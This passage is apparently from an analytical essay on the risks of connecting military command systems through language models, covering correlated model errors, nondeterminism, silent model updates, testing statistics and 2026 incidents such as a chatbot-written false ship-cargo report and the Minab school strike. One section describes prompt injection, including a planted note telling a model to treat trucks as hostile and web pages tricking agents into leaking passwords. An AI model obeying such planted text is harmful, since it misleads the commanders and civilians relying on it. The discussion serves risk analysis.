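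Engineers who connect twelve military systems to one language model need only twelve connectors, but these open a path between every pair of systems, 66 in all. The engineers will probably test each connector, but they are unlikely to test all 66 pairs, let alone the 220 possible groups of three. Twelve systems is about the right number for a real headquarters. The Army is replacing 13 command-and-control systems with Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), according to AFCEA, and 13 systems have 78 pairs.

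An open path between systems does no harm until a request uses it, and access rules can close some paths. A shared database also opens many paths, but ordinary programs that read from it accept only the fields their engineers planned for. A language model can carry any sentence from one system into a request to another, so the systems can interact in more ways than the number of pairs suggests.

### Slack that nobody planned

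Perrow observed that loosely coupled systems often have buffers by luck. One example is "swivel chair" work, in which an analyst retypes data from one system into another. While retyping coordinates, the analyst spends a minute with the record and may notice that the entry is ten years old or that the description does not fit the photograph. The military never designed retyping as a safety check, so it has no reason to replace that check when a program copies the coordinates automatically. The Army lists the end of disconnected systems among the benefits of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) because it shortens the digital kill chain.

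It is hard to know how many errors analysts caught while retyping records, because a corrected coordinate may leave no trace. Retyping also creates errors, and a tired analyst on the hundredth record may notice very little. Unconnected databases can cause harm too when nobody compares them. Joining the systems might therefore reduce the total number of errors but let each remaining one spread further and faster.

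### One fault in several places

A common-mode failure is one fault that disables or misleads several supposedly independent parts at once. A hub is exposed to such failures because everything attached to it depends on the same component. When the Army tested NGC2 at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026, connection problems temporarily cut some soldiers off from parts of the platform, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Because other soldiers were still learning to use their new tablets, they had kept whiteboard maps, which gave them a backup that did not depend on the network.

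When a language model links separate military systems, misleading output is worse than no output, because people notice a blank screen. The usual protection is a second check, and its value depends on whether the two checkers make different mistakes. Suppose 1,000 target files contain an error and each of two checkers misses 5 percent of them. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss the error in 2.5 files on average. If the second checker also misses 60 percent of the errors that the first one missed, both will miss the error in 30 files, twelve times as many.

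| Of 1,000 files with an error | Independent checkers | Second repeats 60% of the first's misses |
|---|---|---|
| First checker misses | 50 | 50 |
| Second checker misses | 50 | 50 |
| Both miss | 2.5 | 30 |

Each checker misses 50 errors in both columns. Testing them separately would give each a score of 95 percent in either case, and only testing both on the same files would show how many errors they both miss.

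### How often models make the same mistakes

Researchers have measured this overlap mostly with multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of about 14,000 questions and 349 models on another of about 12,000. When two models both got a question in the first set wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second set, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

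The 60 percent that Kim and colleagues found is how often two models agreed when both were wrong, whereas the 60 percent in the checking example is how often the second model is wrong when the first one is. Their result matters because two checkers that make the same mistake appear to confirm each other, while different mistakes at least give staff a reason to look again.

A larger panel of models may not help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but someone who did not already know the law could not have told which one to believe. A majority vote was right on 84.3 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model.

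Copies of one model add even less independent judgment. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that the errors of agents running on the same model had a correlation of about 0.68, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. The usual formula for the number of independent opinions in a group of *N* is *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × correlation), which gives about 1.4 for ten such agents. Groups of ten were right 67.6 percent of the time and single agents 70.2 percent, a difference within the margin of error.

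Other results suggest that raw agreement can exaggerate the problem. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models had answered wrongly and attributed some of the agreement to flaws in the test. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reported correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Some of that correlation would appear among any competent forecasters, since an unexpected event surprises all of them.

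Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, ran 38 models on ten benchmarks and measured how much each pair's errors overlapped, on a scale where 0 means no more than chance and 1 means complete overlap. They estimated, question by question, how strongly one wrong answer attracted the other models, and corrected for it. Pairs whose writing was least alike averaged about 0.09, and pairs whose writing was most alike about 0.17. These values are fairly low but above chance, and they leave out mistakes that nearly every model tends to make, which would also mislead a commander.

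None of these studies used target files or satellite images, so it is unknown how much the models' errors would overlap in a military chain, though the overlap is unlikely to be zero. The Pentagon's use of several suppliers therefore gives it only partial protection against shared errors. Even two models with nothing in common would both fail to notice that a database entry was outdated if each received only that entry.

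### When text from one system changes the use of another

An ordinary artillery program only displays a remark attached to a supply record, if it reads the remark at all. A language model receives the remark, an officer's request and a drone report as one body of text, and any part can influence what it does next. Suppose a logistics officer wrote "treat all trucks on this road as hostile" in a supply record for a training exercise last month. If the model retrieves the note while assessing a truck on that road today, it might label the truck hostile even though the supply system, the drone feed and the model are all working normally.

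An enemy could plant such a sentence deliberately. Marro and Torr cite experiments in which malicious web pages tricked agents into disclosing passwords or taking actions their users did not intend. The MCP specification requires developers to treat descriptions of a tool's behavior as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

A hub can also feed the model its own output. If the model writes "probable launcher" in a brief and someone saves the brief to the shared database, the model may retrieve it the next day as an earlier report and write that two sources agree. This is one of Perrow's feedback loops, and it resembles the way the F-14 label spread on Vincennes. Investigators could trace the error only if the system recorded which documents the model had received before it wrote each sentence.

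### Whether a hub is easier to watch

Defenders of integration can reply that building 66 links by hand, one at a time, does not make them safer. Different contractors would have built them over decades, and some links would have no documentation or no remaining expert. With a hub, a security team can inspect twelve connectors, keep one log and cut off a faulty system at a single point. In Perrow's terms, the hub would replace many obscure connections with a few that operators can see.

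NGC2 gives this argument some support. An officer of the 4th Infantry Division told Axios that in recent tests, monitoring software detected unusual behavior in one application and automatically isolated it while investigators checked whether an attacker had compromised it. By then the platform combined more than 40 applications from over 60 companies, and the Army said it scanned the code of each before use. This is one officer's account of one event, and Axios did not report what the investigators found. The Army could hardly have done this with the version that Chiulli reviewed in 2025, which kept no record of what users did. The comparison suggests that a hub is easier to monitor only once it has monitoring tools.

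Monitoring of this kind works best against software that behaves oddly, for example by contacting a system it has never used before. A model that turns "possible launcher" into "launcher" makes the same calls as one that copies the words faithfully, so the log would look normal. To catch the change, a person or another program has to compare the brief with the original report. A hub that stores both documents makes the comparison easier than a room full of separate screens did, if somebody has time to do it.

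## Outputs that vary and models that change without notice

When one model links a dozen military systems, any change in its behavior reaches all of them at once. The model may answer the same question differently on two runs, which engineers call nondeterminism. Its answers may also change because someone has altered the model, its settings or the software around it without telling users, which is a silent version change. An analyst who gets "launcher" on Monday and "water tanker" on Tuesday from the same photograph cannot tell from the screen which of these caused the difference.

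### Why one model gives different answers

At each step, a language model gives every possible next fragment of text a score. The software around it divides each score by a setting called the temperature, raises the number *e* to the power of the result, and scales the resulting values into probabilities that add up to 1. It then draws one fragment at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. A lower temperature makes the draw favor high-scoring fragments more strongly.

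Suppose that at temperature 1 the model gives "hostile" a probability of 70 percent and "unknown" 30 percent. At 0.5 the split becomes 84 to 16, and at 0.1 the model writes "hostile" 99.98 percent of the time. At zero the software always picks the answer with the highest score. Lowering the temperature does not make the answer more accurate. If the aircraft was unknown, a low temperature only hides the 30 percent probability the model gave to that answer.

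Models usually do not give repeatable output even at temperature zero, where they should. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a test that sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City."

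The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition affects the result. Adding 0.1 to 100 billion billion and then subtracting 100 billion billion gives zero, but cancelling the two large numbers first gives 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. When two fragments have nearly equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that choice. Thinking Machines Lab found that the server gives the same results whenever it receives exactly the same set of requests, which counts against many engineers' earlier explanation that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. Users cannot control what others are asking, so in a headquarters the wording of a brief could depend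 on how many colleagues were using the model at that moment.

The company's fix makes the chips add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and with it all 1,000 answers matched. But a smaller model took 42 seconds with the fix, instead of 26, to produce 1,000 short answers. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown, about 34 percent, in another program for running models.

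Both answers about Feynman were true, and much of this variation is probably harmless too. It matters more when different answers lead to different decisions, as in the crisis simulations, where models often answered identical questions differently. Purpose-built software is not perfectly repeatable either. NORAD could not reproduce its 1979 failure, and the Patriot battery at Dhahran tracked less precisely the longer it ran. Those were faults that engineers wanted to remove, whereas a language model on a shared server varies even when everything is working as intended. Removing the variation would not make the model more accurate, since it could still make the same mistake every time.

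### What can change behind the same name

Developers of ordinary software decide when to adopt a new version of a component and can test it first. The supplier of a hosted model, however, can change the model's weights, safety rules or servers while customers' programs keep calling the same address (*Test Before You Deploy*, 2026).

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) lists where such changes happen. The supplier may retrain the model or store its weights with fewer digits to save money. It may also edit only the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each user's question. Safety filters, the documents the model can search and the rules that route a request to one model or another can also change. On three occasions in 2025, users of the social network X received a version of xAI's Grok with an altered system prompt. Two of these incidents were attributed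 to rogue employees and the third to a bad update, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025).

A provider can also change the model behind a name. Abraham and Bucknall found that "deepseek-chat," the name programs use to call the Chinese company DeepSeek's model, had pointed to ten documented releases over nineteen months. Behavior and availability depend on the host too. By default, Microsoft's cloud service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own service does not apply. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, but Amazon's cloud listed the model until September.

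The same study scored nine developers on what they tell the public. A single researcher did the scoring, and a co-author then audited the evidence. All nine developers label their versions, and five document a way to stay on a fixed version. None lets an outsider confirm that the model answering a request is the one the developer's safety report describes. One hosting company, Replicate, identifies each deployment by a code computed from its contents, so a customer can later check that nothing has changed. The other companies could presumably do something similar.

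The scores cover publicly available commercial services. A military customer can negotiate for more information, and an update to a classified network probably needs government approval. Even so, the program office may know about a change while the analyst on the night shift, who most needs to know, does not.

### Measuring the change

The best-known early measurement came from Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, who compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. These are some of their results for GPT-4:

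| Task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | 84% | 51% |
| Writing code that runs exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| The same code with added text removed | 52% | 70% |
| Answering sensitive questions directly | 21% | 5% |
| Medical licensing questions | 87% | 82% |

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied, in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, that the study showed a change in behavior, not a loss of ability. A model acquires its abilities in a long and expensive first stage of training, while developers adjust its behavior cheaply and often. For example, the June version wrote better programs but surrounded them with formatting marks that stopped them from running.

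Narayanan and Kapoor also noticed that the original study had tested only prime numbers. When they tried 500 composites, they found that the March version called nearly every number prime and the June version called nearly every number composite, so neither could really tell the two apart. The revised study tests both primes and composites and still shows a large drop in accuracy. Both findings may be right, because Narayanan and Kapoor left out composites with small factors, while the revised study included easy ones, such as even numbers, that the March version could recognize.

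A change in either a model's ability or its behavior can break a program that depends on it, as Narayanan and Kapoor themselves pointed out. In one of the 2023 tests, GPT-4 found the right answer to a question about two people's political parties but wrote it in the wrong format, and the program calling it reported an error. An error message at least alerts someone, so the medical results are more worrying for a decision chain. The score fell by about four points, but 12 percent of the answers changed, so the June version had corrected some old mistakes and made new ones. Someone who looked only at the average would have seen a slightly worse model and missed that its weaknesses had changed.

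To identify drift, a tester has to know how much an unchanged model's answers vary between runs. Chen and colleagues measured this by running the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 twice each on opinion questions. Repeat runs differed on 2.8 percent of answers for the March version and 7 percent for the June version. Between the two versions, 27 percent of the answers changed, far more than chance variation would explain.

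Newer work suggests that such changes are still common. Chauvin and colleagues sent a one-letter prompt every hour for more than four months to 189 hosted models and recorded the probabilities of the first fragment of the reply. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them, mostly in open-weight models hosted by third parties. The method can detect a single step of retraining, so many of these changes may have had no practical effect. It also works only where the host reveals the probabilities, as 23 percent of the services on one large gateway did, so it cannot show how often the others change.

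In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) found a much larger shift when they tested how OpenAI's models responded to a simulated user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. In August 2025, another team's test of the same 14 scenarios had found about ten times as much harmful behavior as helpful behavior in ChatGPT-5. In October, under the same model name, helpful behavior outweighed harmful behavior by a similar margin. The difference in teams probably does not explain the reversal, because an older model scored about the same in both tests. The model name ended in "latest," which gave customers some warning that the model might change. The change was an improvement, but people who had relied on the August results would still have been wrong about the model.

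Changing a model's settings can have a similar effect. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained two small open-weight models on subtly harmful medical advice, one of which reasons step by step before it answers. Even when three-quarters of that model's training examples were harmful, its answers looked no worse than those of a copy trained only on correct advice. When Kaplan switched off the reasoning, its answers grew steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save time. A headquarters that did so might be using a model that behaves differently than it did in testing, even though its weights had not changed.

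### Thirty thousand clean trials

If a model fails on a fraction *p* of its tasks, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 95 percent confidence, a tester finds the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent. That value is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that a model fails less than once in 10,000 tasks, a tester therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the number of trials needed rises to about 47,000.

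The last column below applies these limits to 1,000 targets, roughly the number US forces hit on the first day of the Iran war.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Flawed outputs that rate would mean for 1,000 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 |

The rule holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Kaplan asks each question in six wordings but counts each question as one independent trial. By that cautious standard, 180 failure-free answers to 30 questions would still leave a failure rate of about 10 percent plausible, while counting every answer would suggest 1.7 percent. Similarly, running 300 target files 100 times each would produce 30,000 results, but these would show how much the model varies on those files and very little about how it handles an unfamiliar truck.

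If an expert needs ten minutes to check each answer, 30,000 answers take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years. If the model were replaced every month and the whole test repeated each time, about 30 experts would have to work full-time to check 360,000 answers a year.

Testing takes less work if staff reuse old files whose correct answers they know and a program grades simple yes-or-no answers. *RADE* (2026) recommends running each new version on both a fixed and a fresh set of requests, then measuring how often it chooses a different type of outcome than the previous version, such as answering instead of referring the case to a person. If 40 of 1,000 files come out differently, staff can inspect those 40. *RADE* acknowledges that this measure misses a changed answer when the type of outcome stays the same. The rule of three still applies, so a test that finds no differences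 in 1,000 files cannot rule out differences in up to 0.3 percent of future files.

The model does not always have to meet the standard alone. If a separate check reliably catches 95 percent of its errors, a model failure rate of 1 in 500 is enough to reach 1 in 10,000 overall, and 1,500 trials without a failure would support the 1 in 500 figure. This makes testing manageable, but only if the check is genuine and makes different mistakes from the model's.

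### Thirty days from release to use

A January 9 strategy memo from the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Pentagon, directs its AI office to work with suppliers so that the military can deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, highlights the same deadline. The memo makes meeting this deadline a primary criterion for buying models and lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" that officials should eliminate. A board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. The memo states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

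Fitting 30,000 trials into 30 days would mean running 1,000 a day, with no time left to study the results. The target would bring a new model every month only if suppliers released them that often. xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia all supply models to the Pentagon, and if each released three a year, that would average one a month.

There is a reasonable case for adopting new models quickly. They are usually more capable than old ones, and a model that fails once in 1,000 tasks is safer than one that fails once in 100, even if nobody has measured the newer one as carefully. But the Pentagon cannot know which model fails less often on its own work until it has tested both, and the crisis simulations showed that a model's results on one kind of question are a poor guide to its results on another. The memo also calls for constant experiments in the field, with feedback from operators within days,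 but that feedback comes after the model is already in use, and operators can report only the errors they notice.

When the Pentagon set out to replace Claude in Maven, staff could reuse their test files and correct answers, but Claude's results did not apply to its replacements. They also could not assume that their prompts would still work, since a few dozen words had halved one small model's escalation scores. The switch took more than seven months, which suggests that replacing a model in classified systems is much slower than the strategy allows for.

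Verdi told Euronews that the department would probably keep the intelligence Claude had provided and that the next provider could use it. If Claude mislabeled a building, its replacement might treat the label as fact months later. In the same article, Schwarz said the military was still in a "trial phase" with these models and was testing them in live environments, which she called a terrible practice when lives are at stake.

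### Accident investigation and learned trust

Fogarty's investigators could compare the Vincennes tapes with what the crew remembered. If an investigator looking into a mistaken strike gives the model the same documents again, the second answer may differ from the one the commander read. In the Feynman test, eight answers in 1,000 used the less common wording. If the wording that misled a commander were that rare, an investigator who repeated the request 50 times would have about a two-in-three chance of never seeing it. The record therefore has to contain the answer itself and the exact model, instructions, filters and settings that produced it.

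The investigator may also no longer have access to the model. Studying a March 2026 strike by replay would require the version of Claude that staff used that day, which the Pentagon says it no longer uses. Even a successful replay would show only what the model can produce, not whether anyone relied on it. These problems make Perrow's theory harder to apply, because an investigator who cannot reconstruct how the model behaved that day will struggle to tell whether an unexpected interaction or a single broken component caused the accident.

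Operators have a related problem because they adapt to how a model behaves. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said that users come to rely on a model acting in one way, and then its behavior "changes without you knowing." Suppose an analyst has learned that a model too often reports launchers under camouflage netting, and she has started to discount those reports. An update fixes the error, but she goes on discounting reports that are now mostly right, so for a while she and the model together do worse than before.

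Variation between runs affects trust differently. An officer who asks the same question twice and gets two different answers may conclude that the evidence is weak, which could be a useful warning. He may also keep asking until he gets an answer he agrees with. Both are guesses that researchers would have to test with real staff.

### The price of keeping a model fixed

A military can avoid much of this by storing one version of an open-weight model on its own servers and leaving it unchanged. Nobody outside can then alter the weights or the system prompt, and the model will still be available to investigators years later. Engineers who control the servers can also make the model's answers repeatable, although Thinking Machines Lab and LMSYS found that this slows the model. They would also have to keep the chips and supporting software unchanged, since a different chip can round numbers differently.

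If the military froze a model, staff would also keep working with its known errors while better models came out, and an enemy would have longer to learn how to deceive it. The military would need its own hardware and specialists, and it could choose only among models whose developers release the weights or agree to install a copy. A frozen model would soon miss the strategy's 30-day target. But freezing it would give testers time to finish their 30,000 trials on the model that soldiers are using.

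## Two episodes of the 2026 Iran war

In the spring of 2026, during the Iran war, a chatbot combined open and secret sources into a false intelligence report that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. Nobody has publicly named the model behind the report. On February 28, the first day of the war, two American missiles hit a school in Minab, partly because nobody had linked an intelligence analyst's notes to the military's target database.

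### The Chinese ship

CNN disclosed the near-boarding on September 18, in Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). The account rests on unnamed people familiar with the incident. As Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) relays it, events ran as follows:

1. US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, supplied intelligence about the manifest, or cargo list, of a Chinese ship in the Middle East.
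2. An analyst at Special Operations Command put that intelligence to a chatbot.
3. The chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence from government databases, and concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program.
4. The analyst used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, then circulated it.
5. Officers took it for ordinary intelligence and prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel got ready to board, and aircraft took off.
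6. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely. They discovered that AI had helped to write it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

Four sources told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship, but only two described the armed boarding party, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war." The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that officials stopped the operation before any action on the water and that the ship sailed on.

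CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, so outsiders cannot judge how far wrong the chatbot was. Misreading a dual-use machine part would be a different error from inventing a cargo. CNN also could not establish whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or a government one. Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* reports that a former senior official told CNN the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial products, so the distinction may matter little for accuracy. It matters more for security, because somebody had either connected the chatbot to secret databases or pasted secret material into it.

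The published accounts also leave out what prompted the closer look. It could have been a routine check, which would mean the military had a working but slow safeguard, or one officer who happened to have doubts, which would mean the outcome depended on luck. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not answer CNN's questions, and no official confirmation, denial or inquiry appears to have followed.

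The formatting step probably contributed a great deal to the mistake. In a chat window, readers can at least see where an answer came from, but a standard report looks like the work of an analyst who has weighed the sources. NORAD's filler messages caused a similar problem in 1980. CNN's sources also described conditions that would make such a mistake more likely. Officials said AI was adding to the pressure on analysts to work quickly, and several sources thought younger analysts trusted the tools too readily, according to Outlook India. The government had no single standard for verifying what the tools produced.

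### The school in Minab

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds. Counts of the dead differ. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, gives more than 150, at least 123 of them children. Associated Press' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) puts the total above 165, and Military Times cites UN and Iranian officials for at least 168, more than 100 of them under 12. The Iranian news agency Fars also counts 168, about 120 of them pupils, according to *پنتاگون در ساعات اول حمله میناب از نقش آمریکا آگاه بود* in the state-aligned newspaper Kayhan.

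The school building was once inside a naval compound of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. Amnesty International, cited by Military Times, found from satellite images that a wall separating the school from the compound appeared between 2013 and 2016. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings. The school had its own website and was active on social media.

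In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. Nobody had linked that tool to MIDB, the military's database for developing targets, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, staff reviewed the building several times without updating its record. A replacement for MIDB was years late, and GAO had criticized the database's long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

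The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, after the wall and the soccer pitch had appeared, so the age of the images cannot be the whole explanation. Somebody either did not look at them closely or did not recognize a school.

Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation described "a cascade of preventable failures" to Bloomberg. The administration wanted an overwhelming first blow, which left less time to choose targets. Staff entered the site into Maven with its old label, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Preparing such lists had once taken hours, and Maven cut much of that work to minutes.

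Several checks might have caught the mistake:

- **Civilian-harm staff.** Their reviews had become routine, though not mandatory. The Pentagon had cut Central Command's team from ten people to one, and no such specialist looked at the Minab site. The officials could not say whether a review would have raised doubts.
- **Target vetting.** This optional step checks the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder could not establish whether Central Command used it. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a campaign.
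- **Image comparison.** Staff can ask computer-vision software to compare old and new satellite photographs. According to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, it is unclear whether anyone did.

### The dispute over AI's part in the strike

On March 12 more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI, including Maven, had identified the school as a target. A few days later Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, said that people had made the error. They said the compound was a deliberate target, meaning one that staff select in advance, and had probably been on a list that Central Command had built over decades. AI mostly helped with unknown or moving targets. Albergotti thought AI would probably have avoided the mistake, because it can take in far more information than human analysts can, and a simple internet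 search would have found the school. Matviyuk, the Ukrainian drone maker, had no inside knowledge but also suspected that the missiles had simply gone to the coordinates they were given.

Six months later, the officials who spoke to Bloomberg said some Central Command staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven. The officials did not know why these staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for the data, but said users of such tools often come to expect more than a contract promises.

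These accounts are compatible. People gave the building its label and failed to correct it, and software ranked the site without detecting that the label was wrong. Some staff then seem to have taken the lack of a warning as a sign that the record was correct. This is an unusual kind of automation bias, because they trusted a check that Maven may never have made. Commander Carlson of USS Sides had similarly trusted Vincennes's radar.

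Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for reasons to disqualify the target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. This gives some support to Albergotti's view that AI could have helped, but nobody has published how many errors the function misses or how many false alarms it raises.

None of these accounts connects Claude to the Minab target. Albergotti describes Claude's work in Maven as scanning and summarizing documents. The strike is good evidence about a fast targeting platform built on poor data, but much weaker evidence about general-purpose models.

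### Official findings on Minab

The Pentagon has published no finding on the school strike. Reuters reported on March 5 that the Pentagon's first internal inquiry had judged US forces probably responsible, and Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026) repeats this. A fuller investigation began in March. In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By September, according to Bloomberg's sources, the investigation had been nearly complete for several months.

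In October, advisers to Hegseth were telling staff that the report would stay private until at least after the midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said officially that the investigation was continuing. Draft defense bills in both chambers of Congress would force the Pentagon to hand over the report. On November 22, after the elections, a Russian article drawing on The Atlantic still described the causes as undisclosed (72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026)).

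In the latest official finding, announced on September 17, the United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, both at Minab and in a strike on Lamerd that killed 22 people. The finding is not binding, as Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes. The mission concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that this failure "went beyond negligence." According to Kayhan, it also found that American forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. Officials cited by Bloomberg instead describe a mistake, and the unreleased report presumably contains evidence that would help decide between the two accounts.

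### The four tests

**Had anyone foreseen the interaction?** The evidence of foresight is stronger for Minab than for the ship. Well before the Minab strike, the analyst had recorded the change at the site, and GAO had criticized the database. In the ship episode, military staff knew that chatbots state falsehoods, and CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before. But none of the accounts mentions an earlier warning that a chatbot's guess could reach commanders as a finished report.

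**Could the operators see what was going wrong?** The officers who received the report on the ship saw neither the analyst's question nor the chatbot's answer. The analyst saw both and could have compared them with the original intelligence. At Minab, the planners saw a military label, and the note that contradicted it was in a tool that did not feed their database. But much of the other evidence, including the school's website, was public.

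Officials had time to stop the boarding, and did so with aircraft already in the air. A cargo ship moves slowly, so they could probably have checked days earlier if anyone had thought to. At Minab the record had been wrong for years, and the building was a fixed target. Planners had a real military reason to strike many places at once, because they wanted to paralyze Iran's forces before those forces could respond. That set a deadline for the campaign as a whole, but it does not explain why the strike on this building could not have waited a day.

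Before acting on the false report, officers could have asked Special Operations Command Pacific for the manifest or arranged for the ship to be followed. The Minab planners could have run at least the three checks described above, and could also have removed the site from the first day's list.

On these answers, the Minab strike most resembles the Patriot failure at Dhahran, since most of the disaster came from a known weakness that the organization had left in place. Perrow's theory adds that the unlinked note, the cuts to civilian-harm staff, the rush and the mistaken faith in Maven were separate problems, each more dangerous because the others had removed a chance to catch it. Perrow would still ask how many other first-day targets had old records and received the same hurried treatment. If hundreds did and their labels were correct, those conditions cannot explain the strike by themselves.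 The most important difference may be that this site's use had changed.

The ship episode is a near miss, since nobody was hurt. It has more of Perrow's interactive complexity and less of his tight coupling, which puts it in the same cell as his "military adventures." It involved a component failure, because the chatbot was wrong and the analyst did not check. But the second AI tool appears to have done exactly what the analyst asked, and its correctly formatted report made the first error harder to notice. Leveson's point about parts that work as intended but combine unsafely applies here, even though one part had already failed.

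### Joined and unjoined systems

The two cases seem to need opposite remedies. Better links between databases might have saved the school, while a link between open and secret sources helped to create the false report about the ship. After Minab, some targeting experts hoped that more connections and more AI would reduce errors, according to The Decoder. They suggested an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps, which would send any discrepancy to a person.

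A link can carry the original record or a conclusion drawn from several records. At Minab, an ordinary program could have displayed the 2019 note beside the target entry without interpreting either, and a planner would have read the analyst's own words. The chatbot in the ship case passed on only its conclusion, so anyone who doubted it had to reconstruct the evidence. A language model linked to both Minab databases might have flagged the contradiction, or it might have written a smooth paragraph that gave the official label more weight than the old note.

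The ship episode therefore somewhat supports the argument that a general-purpose model adds unforeseen interactions. A program that looked up cargo codes could have returned the wrong code, but it could not have combined the code with intercepted messages and written a finding about nuclear weapons. Human analysts can also do that, and the label on the Minab school shows how long a human error can last. Nobody has published how many AI-assisted reports were sound that spring, or how often reports written without AI caused similar alarms, and one near miss described by unnamed sources is not enough to tell whether AI made such alarms more common.

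### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026, The Intercept, with the monitoring group Airwars, attempted a before-and-after comparison of civilian harm. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) covers alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after December 2017, when the military introduced Maven's AI at Baledogle Airbase, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. The figures in the first three rows below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a blog's summary of the article. The last row divides the deaths by the strikes.

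| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum count | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

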